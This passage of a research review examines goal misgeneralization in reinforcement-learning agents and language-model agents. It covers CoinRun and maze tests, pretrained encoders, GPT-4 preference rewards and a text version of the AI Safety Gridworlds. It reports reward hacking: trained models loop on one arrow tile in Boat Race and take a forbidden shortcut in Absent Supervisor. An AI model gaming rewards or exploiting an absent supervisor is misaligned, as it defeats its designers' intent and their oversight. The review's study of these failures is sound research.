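It's not clear that the baseline was pursuing a wrong goal in this task. An arm that reaches for the usual part of the table and misses the cup may have learned a proxy, but it may also be trying to grasp the cup and misjudging distances that never occurred in training, which would be a failure of capability. The success rate doesn't distinguish these explanations, and Kim and colleagues don't count how often the arm reached into the region where the cup had been during training. The baseline also received no instruction, whereas fine-tuned ARP had both a description of the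 task and a signal that tracked progress, either of which might have helped.

### What the InstructRL comparison can and cannot show

InstructRL used an encoder pretrained on millions of captioned images and an instruction that named the right target. It still misgeneralized, in that it performed well below ARP in testing but not in training. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the agent taking the end of the level as its goal. A pretrained encoder and a correct instruction are therefore not enough to make an imitation agent pursue the intended goal. This fits the objection that an agent has no reason to prefer the goal over a proxy if the two always coincide in its training data.

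How the agent used language also made a difference. InstructRL and ARP had the same visual encoder, demonstrations, type of policy network and sentence, but ARP, which used CLIP to turn the sentence into a score at every step, did better. However, CLIP is a second pretrained model, so ARP had more pretrained knowledge as well as a better way of using it.

The comparison doesn't show whether pretraining InstructRL's visual encoder reduced misgeneralization, increased it or made no difference. That would require a comparison with a text-conditioned agent that trained its encoder from scratch on the same demonstrations. The paper's one from-scratch comparison on the games replaces the model that computes the score, not the policy's visual encoder. Liu and colleagues did compare InstructRL with an agent trained from scratch, but on robot tasks, where the from-scratch agent didn't benefit from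 a larger encoder and needed strong regularization to avoid overfitting.

Results from other CoinRun agents can't fill this gap. Kim and colleagues trained their agents on a few hundred recorded episodes, while Langosco and colleagues trained the original agents with reinforcement learning on far more levels. A difference between the two groups of agents could come from the training method, the amount of data or the image resolution as easily as from M3AE.

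The published code can also train InstructRL without an instruction, but the paper doesn't report that result for the games. If removing the instruction left the CoinRun score unchanged, the baseline would not really be using the text, and its failure would be weak evidence about whether language can help an agent that does.

Kim and colleagues also didn't measure how often the agents pursued the proxy, so part of ARP's lead in CoinRun could come from agents picking up the coin by accident.

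Finally, the test levels moved the target and also used unfamiliar visual themes. An agent could therefore score badly because it runs past the coin or because it doesn't recognize a pit against a new background. Testing the agents on new themes with the coin still at the right end would have shown how much of the drop comes from appearance. The agents' similar training scores don't rule out a difference in how well they handle new themes, because the training levels used familiar ones.

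### Studies that swap only the encoder

A cleaner experiment would use the displaced-coin test or a moved-target maze and vary only the policy's visual encoder. One group of agents would start from random weights, and others would use encoders pretrained on ImageNet, on captioned images as in CLIP, or on unlabelled images as in DINO. No study published by early December 2026 appears to have done this. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, one of the most detailed recent studies of goals in mazes, used only randomly initialised networks.

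Several studies swap encoders in other tasks, mostly to test how agents handle changes in a task's appearance. *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026) trained agents with PPO in a simulated house and then changed how the house looked. On the first level of the test, the standard agent succeeded 52% of the time. An agent with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, pretrained on images without labels, succeeded 72% of the time, but agents with two other frozen encoders, I-JEPA and MAE, reached at most 47% and 35%. The goal stayed the same throughout, so these results measure robustness to changes in appearance, not which goal an agent learns. They still show that pretrained encoders can differ widely in their effects, since only DINOv2 improved on the standard agent.

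The evidence on unfamiliar appearances is mixed even for agents of similar design. Two studies tested model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan or train. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared a range of pretrained encoders with encoders learned from scratch. Under unfamiliar conditions, VC-1 was the only pretrained encoder that performed well in both of the study's domains, and in one domain the pretrained encoders did worse than those learned from scratch.

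*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports results more favourable to pretraining. Agents coped better with changed scenes when their encoder was better at identifying which part of the image an object covers, with a correlation of about 0.8 in both a driving task and a table-top task. Performance in familiar scenes was a poor predictor of performance in changed ones, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.50.

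In that study, frozen CLIP did much worse than frozen DINOv2, but the two performed about equally well when fine-tuned. Frozen CLIP probably did worse because it represents an image as a whole better than it represents where things are in it. In a coin experiment, an agent has to know where the coin is to turn towards it, so a null result with frozen CLIP might not hold for DINOv2.

*More Structure, Not More Capacity* (2026) trained robot agents by imitation and tested them with objects and goals in positions they had never seen. All the agents use the same frozen DINO backbone. Some receive its features as one vector for the whole image or as a grid of patches, and others receive them sorted into "slots", each meant to hold one object. Because the backbone is the same, the study attributes differences in behaviour to the module that sorts features into slots. It concludes that a strong pretrained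 backbone is not enough if pretraining has suppressed information that the task needs. But the study only compares ways of organizing pretrained features, so it doesn't show what pretraining contributes. Unfamiliar positions also don't by themselves make an agent choose between a goal and a proxy.

*Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) has the clearest comparison of encoders, on a set of simulated robot tasks called LIBERO. A vision transformer averaged 78.1% success when it started from random weights and 97.0% when it started from DINOv2 weights. But pretraining a ResNet, an older type of image network, on labelled ImageNet pictures lowered its average from 82.1% to 74.5%.

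The drop was largest in the part of LIBERO where the agent must work out which of several goals to pursue. The ResNet succeeded there 72.8% of the time when trained from random weights but only 37.0% with ImageNet pretraining. The agents could still identify the task with 100% accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that pretraining led them to pursue the wrong goals. The study attributes the failures to a lack of fine visual detail.

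## Whether better perception alone explains the gains

A pretrained model could raise an agent's test score just by helping it see and play better. The ARP agent receives a running score, normally from fine-tuned CLIP, of how well the screen matches the instruction. To find out how much pretraining contributed, Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with a smaller image-text model trained from scratch. On CoinRun, pretraining improved results on training and test levels by about the same proportion, as one would expect from better play. In the mazes, it greatly improved training scores but barely improved test scores.

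### A reward model trained from scratch

The smaller model learned from the same two losses that Kim and colleagues used to fine-tune CLIP, one for smooth progress towards the goal and one for predicting the agent's actions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of expert-normalized scores over three runs. The last column is the test score divided by the training score.

| Test | Reward model | Training levels | Test levels | Test ÷ training |
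|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Fine-tuned CLIP | 90.28% ± 1.59 | 72.36% ± 3.48 | 0.80 |
| CoinRun | From scratch | 77.08% ± 1.04 | 62.48% ± 5.32 | 0.81 |
| Maze I | Fine-tuned CLIP | 75.47% ± 2.33 | 36.13% ± 0.78 | 0.48 |
| Maze I | From scratch | 18.87% ± 5.87 | 32.52% ± 2.71 | 1.72 |
| Maze II | Fine-tuned CLIP | 64.18% ± 3.62 | 40.95% ± 2.97 | 0.64 |
| Maze II | From scratch | 22.51% ± 9.78 | 37.62% ± 8.73 | 1.67 |

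On CoinRun, both agents keep about 80% of their training score when the coin moves. To see what this could mean, take the earlier formula for the coin rate, $C=gs+(1-g)a$, and divide it by $s$:

$$\frac{C}{s}=g+(1-g)\,\frac{a}{s}.$$

Here $g$ is the share of levels in which the agent pursues the coin, $s$ is its success rate when it does, and $a$ is its accidental pickup rate. If better play raises $s$ and $a$ in the same proportion, $C/s$ changes only if $g$ does. If we use the training score as a rough stand-in for $s$, the two agents seem to pursue the coin about equally often, and the difference between them seems to be that the pretrained one plays better.

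This inference is fragile because $g$ depends heavily on $a/s$. A ratio of 0.80 gives $g=0.5$ if $a/s$ is 0.6, but $g=0.33$ if $a/s$ is 0.7. Kim and colleagues did not measure accidental pickups, so agents with the same ratio could have learned different goals. The 9.9-point gain on the test levels is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 3.7 points.

In Maze I, pretraining quadruples the training score but adds only 3.6 points to the test score. If the agents had become better at reaching cheese wherever it was, the test score should have risen much more. The pretrained reward may mainly have helped the agents reach the usual corner, though Kim and colleagues don't report how often the agents went there.

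In Maze II, pretraining nearly triples the training score but adds only 3.3 points to the test score, a gain well within the spread between runs. The line was already placed randomly during training, so a habit of going to one place can't explain the small test gain. The agents may have preferred the yellow gem or had trouble with the new backgrounds. Kim and colleagues randomly changed the colours and rotation of the images in CoinRun training but not in maze training, so the maze agents were probably less prepared for levels that looked different.

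With frozen CLIP, ARP scored 63.32% on CoinRun's test levels, almost the same as with the model trained from scratch, although its training score was 12.5 points higher. Pretraining alone was therefore associated with better play on familiar levels, but the agent reached hardly any more of the displaced coins. The pretrained model took the lead on the test levels only after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the game.

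### Why the ratios are unreliable

The from-scratch agents scored higher in the test mazes than in the training mazes, so the ratio can't simply be the share of skill that agents keep when moved from training to test mazes. Training and test scores are measured relative to different experts, but this probably doesn't fully explain the higher test scores. It would account for the Maze I result only if the test expert succeeded just 58% as often as the training expert.

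Distance is a more likely cause in Maze I. The training cheese was always in the corner farthest from the mouse's starting point, while displaced cheese is often closer, so an agent that wanders will find it more often. If so, much of the from-scratch agent's 32.52% may be accidental, and the pretrained agent's 36.13% is not much better. In Maze II, where the training line was in random places, the reason for the high ratio is unclear.

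The training scores are also less precise than the test scores, because Kim and colleagues measured them over 100 episodes but used 1,000 levels for testing. For a single agent that succeeds 75% of the time, 100 episodes give a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

The two reward models differ in size as well as pretraining, so a larger model trained from scratch might have done better. More importantly, the policy used the pretrained M3AE encoder in both versions, so even the "from scratch" agent could use whatever M3AE had learned about coins.

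The from-scratch reward may have hurt performance. On CoinRun's training levels, InstructRL, which receives no reward signal, did about as well as ARP with frozen CLIP, while ARP with the from-scratch reward did clearly worse than both. The gap between the two versions of ARP therefore includes any harm from the from-scratch reward as well as any benefit from the pretrained one.

### Signs that the policy uses the reward signal

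Kim and colleagues' other ablations provide better evidence that something besides general playing skill changed. ARP's policy normally learns to predict both the expert's next action and the return, which is the sum of future rewards. The researchers removed return prediction on CoinRun and tested the agent with both versions of CLIP.

| Policy predicts the return | CLIP | Training levels | Test levels |
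|---|---|---|---|
| No | Frozen | 90.28% ± 4.21 | 56.32% ± 3.55 |
| No | Fine-tuned | 92.01% ± 3.18 | 56.28% ± 2.01 |
| Yes | Frozen | 89.58% ± 2.08 | 63.32% ± 2.01 |
| Yes | Fine-tuned | 90.28% ± 1.59 | 72.36% ± 3.48 |

All four agents did about equally well in training, but their test scores ranged from 56% to 72%. A general improvement in play should have raised the training scores too. Without return prediction, fine-tuning CLIP made no difference, so the policy probably made little use of the reward signal. With return prediction, the better signal from fine-tuning led the agent to collect more of the displaced coins.

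Better perception could still explain the gains, because a fine-tuned reward signal might also help an agent handle the new visual themes of the test levels.

It's also surprising that return prediction matters this much. Episodes last at most 500 steps, and Kim and colleagues divide all returns by 1,000, so the prediction error is small even before they multiply it by a weight of 0.01. With fine-tuned CLIP, the test score stayed between 71.69% and 73.37% when they varied this weight from 0.001 to 1. They used only three runs per setting, so the result needs replication.

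The same experiment shows that the ratio of test score to training score can be misleading. At a weight of 1, the training score fell to 81.25% and the test score was 73.37%. The ratio rose from 0.80 to 0.90, mostly because the agent got worse at the training levels.

Kim and colleagues also tested the two fine-tuning losses separately on CoinRun. The action-prediction loss, which is meant to make CLIP ignore backgrounds, raised the test score from 63.32% to 67.34%. The smoothness loss alone, which makes the reward track progress, raised it to 70.35%, and both losses together raised it to 72.36%. Tracking progress therefore seems to help more than ignoring backgrounds, although each score comes from only three runs. Moving right also counted as progress in the demonstrations, so the larger gain doesn't show that the reward tracked the coin.

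In another ablation, they computed the reward from an irrelevant sentence about where a machine-learning conference would take place. Scores fell in both training and testing, which confirms that the policy relies on the reward, but the fall in training means the agents also became worse players. A more informative control would use an instruction that names the proxy, such as "go to the right end of the level". If agents then ran past coins they collected under the normal instruction, the words would clearly be affecting the goal.

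For further evidence, Kim and colleagues compared the policies' internal states over the last ten steps of episodes from ten CoinRun test levels. For each step in one episode, they found the most similar state in a second episode, then the state in the first episode most similar to that one. They counted a step as consistent if this led back to within one step of where it started. When they compared a successful and a failed episode from the same level, 35.09% of steps were consistent for InstructRL and 5.65% for ARP with fine-tuned CLIP. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that ARP can distinguish goal-reaching behaviour from misleading behaviour.

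But ARP's policy receives the return as an input, so its internal states could differ between success and failure whatever goal it pursues. The figures for pairs of successful episodes in different levels should be high, but they were 22.66% for InstructRL and 29.07% for ARP, and choosing the final step at random would give 28%.

### New appearances with the same goal

Studies outside the coin and maze tests show how much the choice of encoder can matter when the goal never changes. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) trained 240 encoders, each of which reduced a simulated image of a robot finger and a cube to ten numbers. They then froze the encoders and used reinforcement learning to train 11,520 policies to either touch the cube or push it to a target.

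The encoders trained on cubes in eight colours, but the policies trained on only four of them. Träuble and colleagues tested the policies on the other four colours, on colours that were new to the encoder too, on a sphere, and on a real robot. They also trained small networks to read the cube's position and rotation from the encoder's output. The accuracy of these networks after a change in appearance reliably predicted how well the policies would perform after a similar change. Their accuracy on familiar images helped predict policy performance only for colours in the encoder's training data.

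The object was in a random place in every training episode, so the policy couldn't earn the reward by always going to the same place. The study therefore measures whether an encoder can still locate an object that looks different. All the encoders were pretrained, so the results don't show whether pretraining is better than training from scratch.

The sphere test does raise a question about goals, though Träuble and colleagues didn't design it for that. With familiar colours, every policy moved the finger to within 5 cm of the sphere on average, which the researchers count as robust behaviour. But training only on cubes rewards "touch the cube" and "touch the object" equally, so a designer who wanted the robot to touch only cubes would call the same behaviour goal misgeneralization.

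Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, compared PIE-G, which uses a frozen encoder pretrained on ImageNet, with methods that learn their encoders on the task. The agents learned control tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk, and then performed them with video playing in the background. With the most distracting videos, PIE-G beat the best of the other methods by 55% on average, with gains ranging from 2% to 127% across six tasks. With easier videos, it was best on only two of the six.

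Yuan and colleagues define their tests as versions of one task that differ only in what the agent observes. The simulated figure has to walk in every version, so an agent can't do well in training by pursuing one goal and then pursue a different one in testing. PIE-G also worked best with features from an early layer of the network. Early layers mostly respond to edges and textures, so the improvement probably doesn't come from recognizing whole objects, the ability that should help an agent seek a coin.

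Better vision can have a large effect even in a test that seems to be about goals. In the part of LIBERO with several possible goals, *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* reports a success rate of 37.0% for the agent with the ImageNet-pretrained ResNet and 95.8% for the agent with DINOv2, even though both agents always identified the right task. When the encoders' outputs were used to predict the expert's actions, ResNet's explained 73% of the variation and DINOv2's explained 81%. A fairly small difference in what the encoder represents can thus accompany a much larger difference in success.

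### Why studies of pretrained encoders disagree

Pretraining can also make agents worse. *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* tested agents on ten tasks, using about 80% of the possible colours, sizes or arrangements for training and the rest for testing. Agents with frozen pretrained encoders learned no faster than agents that trained their encoders from scratch and mostly did worse on the unfamiliar versions. Pretraining an encoder on images from the task itself didn't solve the problem.

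The goal stayed the same here too. In one task, the cubes varied in colour and size, but the robot always had to put the red cube on the green one. The study attributes the poor results mainly to errors in predicting reward. Agents with larger errors of this kind tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.66. Errors in predicting the next state had a much weaker correlation with score (−0.22).

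This finding suggests another way pretraining could fail in CoinRun. Pretraining on images usually involves no reward, so an encoder may discard details that the reward depends on. If it discards the coin, the agent will be harder to train toward the intended goal. But good reward prediction on standard training levels wouldn't show that the agent has learned to pursue the coin, because the end wall predicts the reward just as well.

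*Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* explains part of the disagreement by testing both mild and severe changes. When a robot arm had to handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar positions, performance fell by an average of 4.7% across all encoders, and the agent with an encoder trained from scratch did best. When the table was also darker, that agent's performance fell by 106%, so it did worse than an agent acting at random. The performance of an agent with a partly fine-tuned DINOv2 encoder fell by 28%.

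A driving task gave similar results. At night or in fog or rain, the agent trained from scratch lost 87% of its performance, while the one with frozen DINOv2 lost 33%. The apparent benefit of pretraining therefore depends on how severe the visual change is. In Kim and colleagues' CoinRun test, the new visual themes alone could give an encoder a clear lead.

Fine-tuning the whole encoder removed most of the protection against severe changes. Agents with fully fine-tuned encoders tended to look away from the darker table, like the agent trained from scratch. Nothing suggests that the robot was pursuing another goal when it looked away. It had probably just lost the ability to do the task. Maps of the parts of the image that CLIP responded to suggest that full fine-tuning had made it rely on the texture of the original table. Fine-tuning on standard CoinRun levels carries a similar risk.

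### Game images and a failed CLIP reward

Most pretrained encoders learned from photographs or real-world video, which may limit their usefulness in games. *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games* (Schäfer, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 encoders in agents that imitated human players. In Minecraft and Minecraft Dungeons, frozen DINOv2 beat encoders trained on the task, but it did not in Counter-Strike, which looks the most realistic of the three. Similarity to photographs is therefore not the only factor. Schäfer and colleagues note that targets in the Counter-Strike task have little contrast with the grey background.

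The tests scored the agents on chopping a tree, making progress through a level and shooting enemies. These scores measure how well an agent sees and acts, since none of the tests makes it choose between two goals that earned the same reward in training.

*IPR-1* (2025) found no such advantage on images from retro games. It compared three versions of an encoder that fed a model for predicting how the game would continue. An encoder pretrained on internet video and then frozen gave the worst predictions. Fine-tuning it helped, but training one from scratch on game images worked best. This experiment is even further from a test of goals, because it measures prediction rather than an agent's behavior.

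*Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Adaptively Pretrained Visual Encoder* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining also sped up learning and raised scores in control tasks, Atari games and a memory test set in mazes. A faster learner would presumably master the standard CoinRun levels sooner, but it could do so by learning to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

A pretrained model can also fail to help at all when it supplies the reward. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) tried CLIP as a reward model in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. At each step, the reward depended on how well the image matched a description of the completed task, such as "the agent has opened the door and reached the green square". A second description, of an agent far from its goal, served as a baseline to stabilize training. The agent made no progress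 on any of the three tasks tested.

Creus Castanver and colleagues suspect that CLIP is poor at spatial reasoning and can't interpret abstract images in which the agent is a red triangle and a door is a coloured outline. The descriptions may also have contributed to the problem, because some mention past events, such as picking up a key, that a single image may not show. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in ARP, whose reward also compares the text with one image at a time.

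On two of the three tasks, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent without CLIP also made no progress, so the result doesn't show that the CLIP reward made learning worse.

The main method in *ARM-FM* did solve these tasks. It uses a language model to divide each task into steps and write code that rewards the agent for completing them. The code checks directly in the game whether the agent is holding a key or whether a door is open, so the reward doesn't depend on interpreting an image. This suggests that CLIP's difficulty was at least partly with perception, although rewarding each step also makes a task easier to learn.

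ARP could probably learn despite an imperfect CLIP signal because it also had an expert's actions to imitate. The MiniGrid agent had to learn from rewards, and it never became competent enough to test which goal it had learned.

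## Language models as judges and as players in mazes and grid worlds

A language model can judge the runs of a maze agent trained from scratch, and its preferences then become part of the agent's reward. It can also play the maze from a text description. The judge's preferences add information about the intended goal, and the player's prompt usually states that goal, so neither setup directly shows which goal a pretrained model would learn from an ambiguous reward.

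### GPT-4's preferences as a reward

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Houda Nait El Barj and Théophile Sautory used the version of Maze I where, during training, the cheese lies in a region around the top right corner. They trained one agent for 75 million time steps on the ordinary reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. They trained a second agent the same way for two thirds of that time, then paused training and changed its reward.

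During the pause, the researchers showed samples from 300 training runs to GPT-4 Turbo and asked how the agent might fail in other settings. In 80% of queries, GPT-4's answer included the problem that the training mazes don't separate the cheese from its location. The researchers still had to choose which problems to act on. One sample answer lists eight possible problems, including moving walls and fake cheeses, and the researchers used only the one about location.

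The researchers then put the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and recorded 158 runs. They formed 1,800 pairs of runs, each from mazes of the same size. GPT-4 received each maze as a grid of numbers and each run as a list of coordinates, and chose the run it preferred. It chose the run shown second more often than the first (56% of pairs against 43%), so the researchers asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

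A small image network $\hat R$ learned to reproduce these preferences. It assigns a number to each step of a run, and the predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers run 1 to run 2 is

$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}},$$

where $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the totals over the two runs. On pairs kept out of its training data, the network was right at least 95% of the time when it predicted a clear preference, but it found only about half of GPT-4's clear preferences.

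For the last 25 million steps, the agent went back to its original training mazes with the reward

$$R'=\lambda\hat R+(1-\lambda)R .$$

With $\lambda=1$ the learned reward replaces the ordinary one completely. The researchers also tried $\lambda=0.5$.

The agent trained with the learned reward earned more test reward than the standard agent for training regions of size 2 to 7 and size 9, with the largest gain at size 4. The two agents earned about the same test reward at the other sizes, including size 1. Both earned the maximum reward in training. Nait El Barj and Sautory attribute the gains to the learned reward's penalty for going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. At size 1, the cheese is always in the corner, so the penalty never applies during training. In large regions, the standard agent already learns to look for the cheese, so there is less to correct.

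The paper doesn't state how many random seeds it used. It mentions only "two RL agents", so each comparison may rest on a single run of each, and any one of the gains could be an ordinary difference between runs. The pattern across sizes is more convincing, because seven sizes improved and none got clearly worse. If each of those seven differences were a coin flip, the chance of all seven favouring the new method would be 1 in 128. That calculation assumes the sizes are independent, which they aren't if they shared one reward model.

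### What GPT-4 added

Nait El Barj and Sautory also tested GPT-4 on its own. In 77% of 100 examples, it correctly judged whether a route reached the cheese, but it solved only 10% of 50 mazes, all of which needed three moves or fewer. They see this as a promising sign that a language model can supervise a task it can't perform.

The two figures aren't directly comparable. Half of the 100 routes reached the cheese, so guessing would score 50% on the judging task but close to nothing on the solving task. Judging a route is also very easy here, since a few lines of code could check without error whether its coordinates end on the square marked as cheese.

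The experiment changes more than the judge. The reward model learned from 158 runs in mazes with moved cheese, along with labels indicating which runs were better. The second agent never trained in such mazes, as the paper emphasizes, but its reward carried information from them that the standard agent never received. The experiments with randomly placed coins showed that even a few levels that separate goal and proxy can redirect an agent, so the new mazes may account for much of the improvement.

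One control would be to have a program label the same 1,800 pairs by checking which runs reached the cheese. If the agent improved just as much, GPT-4's pretraining would have contributed nothing beyond labels that the designers could have written themselves. A second control would be to have GPT-4 compare runs from the original training mazes only. Any improvement would then have to come from GPT-4's own knowledge.

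The prompt included the intended goal, so GPT-4 didn't have to work it out. The mouse was supposed to get to the cheese, and to keep doing so in other environments.

The researchers say the learned reward encourages exploration, so the agent may also have reached some of the extra cheese by accident. Before any feedback from GPT-4, the agent already reached the cheese within 50 steps in 46% of the 158 runs. The paper doesn't report how often each agent went to the corner instead.

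### A language model that knows its goal

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI, as a player, without training it on the task. The prompt showed the whole grid as text and asked the model to reach the goal square, and the model chose one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from empty rooms to full mazes without loops.

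A search algorithm computed which moves from each position lie on a shortest path to the goal. The model chose such a move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Walls made a bigger difference, lowering the rate from 100% in empty rooms to 66.6% in full mazes.

Arghal and colleagues then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. These changes don't change the difficulty, and none had a statistically significant effect on the model's play. An agent with a habit of heading for one corner would have done worse when the goal moved to the other side. But GPT-OSS-20B never trained on grids with the goal in a fixed corner, so it had no particular reason to learn that habit.

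Adding a key did affect the model's behaviour. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 97% of its moves were optimal, and 75% of the rest went towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The main results don't report how often the model took the same path with the key removed, which would be the equivalent of the invisible coin comparison.

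Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during pretraining to associate keys with progress in games, and that the stated goal doesn't fully suppress this association. Unlike the agents in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' key-and-chest world, GPT-OSS-20B had no reward to learn from in these grids, so its attraction to keys must come from earlier training. Pretraining can evidently give a model a proxy goal, though the effect on its success rate here was small. On the two-path grids, the model succeeded in 75.5% of runs without the key and 71.4% with it, a gap that could easily be chance with about 100 runs of each kind.

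### Wrong moves on a wrong map

An agent can make a wrong move because it has the wrong goal or because it is wrong about where the goal is. To separate the two, Arghal and colleagues tried to read how the model represents the grid from its internal activity. They trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts what a square contains from the square's coordinates and numbers inside the model. It classified about 70% of squares correctly. Its maps were blurred, but on average the predicted positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

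They then computed the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs about the grid, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, cause a substantial share of the failures.

The average hides a large range:

| Wall density | Best moves on the real grid | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
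|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (full maze) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Mistaken maps explain most of the model's errors where errors are rare, but little more than a third in full mazes, where it goes wrong most often. If each density contributed the same number of moves, about 51% of all wrong moves would fit the decoded map. Some of those would fit by chance, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal.

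Across grid sizes, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did (86.9% against 82.5%). If the model acted on the decoded map, the decoded map should predict its moves better. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to their choice of only the most likely square for the goal, which discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the decoded map matched more moves than the real grid did, though a more permissive test will always match more moves.

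They have less evidence that the map causes the moves. In preliminary experiments, they replaced the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was elsewhere. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing it in a single layer had no effect at the points where the probe had read the map. Similar replacements had a clearer effect on the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied.

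### Visible and hidden scores

The AI Safety Gridworlds are nine small environments from 2017. In some of them, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the designer wants. They mostly test misspecified rewards, unlike the displaced-coin test, where the training reward is correct. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the environments into text for language models. They first only prompted four models, and later trained smaller ones.

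The prompts for the first four models described the grid, the agent's symbol and the four possible moves. Çağatan and Zhao left out the objective to keep the models from recognizing a known test and imitating safe behaviour. Each model played 100 episodes from five seeds. The table gives visible and hidden scores in three environments, with approximate maximums in the last row.

| Model | Boat Race, visible / hidden | Absent Supervisor, visible / hidden | Tomato Watering, visible / hidden |
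|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 / −14.0 | 14.8 / 0.4 | 10.7 / 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 / 12.7 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 13.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 / −9.1 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 / 48.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Maximum | 50 / 45 | 40 / 40 | 55 / 15 |

In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but earns visible reward for stepping onto arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. In Absent Supervisor, the agent loses visible points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can make dry plants look watered.

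Çağatan and Zhao describe the results as specification gaming, which means earning reward in a way the designer didn't intend, but that reading is doubtful for the prompted models. The prompt lists recent grids and moves but apparently no rewards, so the models had to guess their task from the symbols. In Absent Supervisor, they took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, probably because they didn't know what the tile meant. An agent exploiting the supervisor's absence would have gone around the tile when the supervisor was present.

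A model can also get a good hidden score by accident. In an environment with a tile that may shut the agent down, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.3 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum, because it didn't avoid the tile. Its written reasoning shows that it mistook the tile for an item to collect. When it was shut down, it concluded that it had picked up the item.

To test whether the missing objective explained the failures, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking still scored higher, at 48.4, without any stated goal, and they conclude that the prompt isn't the main problem. But the instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models. The rest may reflect how well each model plays, and they didn't give Qwen3-235B-Thinking the same instruction.

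They then trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The algorithm, GRPO, has a model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Before training, all four models scored near the minimum. Afterwards, the two larger models reached a visible score of about 22 in Boat Race but a hidden score near zero, because they had learned to step on and off one arrow repeatedly. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached a visible score of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, but these runs ended before training had fully converged.

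The Boat Race loop earned almost as much visible reward as completing laps. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which did complete laps, got only 24 visible points, so the estimated maximum of 50 is probably too high for these 50-step episodes. The visible reward therefore gave the trained models little reason to switch to laps, and they never tried one during training. Finer credit for individual steps, a longer history and a bonus for varied outputs did not stop such behavior in the environments where Çağatan and Zhao tested them. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but didn't prevent it. Çağatan and Zhao blame the models' initial competence, which leads the models straight to the nearest source of reward and keeps them from finding alternatives. If so, a pretrained model's initial tendencies strongly influence what it learns.

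### Goals from a prompt and goals from a reward

An agent in the displaced-coin test has to learn its goal from an ambiguous reward, because the coin is always at the right end of the training levels. Naming the goal in a prompt removes the ambiguity for any model that understands the sentence. The test then measures whether the model can find the goal, reach it and ignore distractions. If a prompted language model fetches a displaced coin, it has followed an instruction, which doesn't show what it would have learned from the training levels.

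Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that one can simply state the goal therefore looks largely right for agents that only receive prompts. GPT-OSS-20B mostly headed for the square it was told to reach, and stating the goal helped a lot in Boat Race. But the results with useless keys show that other associations can still interfere.

A prompt can also leave the goal ambiguous. Google DeepMind (2022) described an experiment in which the language model Gopher had to infer its task from ten worked examples in the prompt. Each example was an arithmetic expression with two unknown values, which the model had to ask for before calculating. Both "ask for whatever is missing" and "always ask something first" fit all ten examples. When given an expression with nothing missing, Gopher tended to ask a needless question. The prompt serves the same role here as training levels, so the goal can be ambiguous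 without any change to the model's weights.

An agent may also be told part of its goal and have to infer the rest. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, built a simple environment where they could specify some goals to the agent but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and it was often hard to explain which one they chose.

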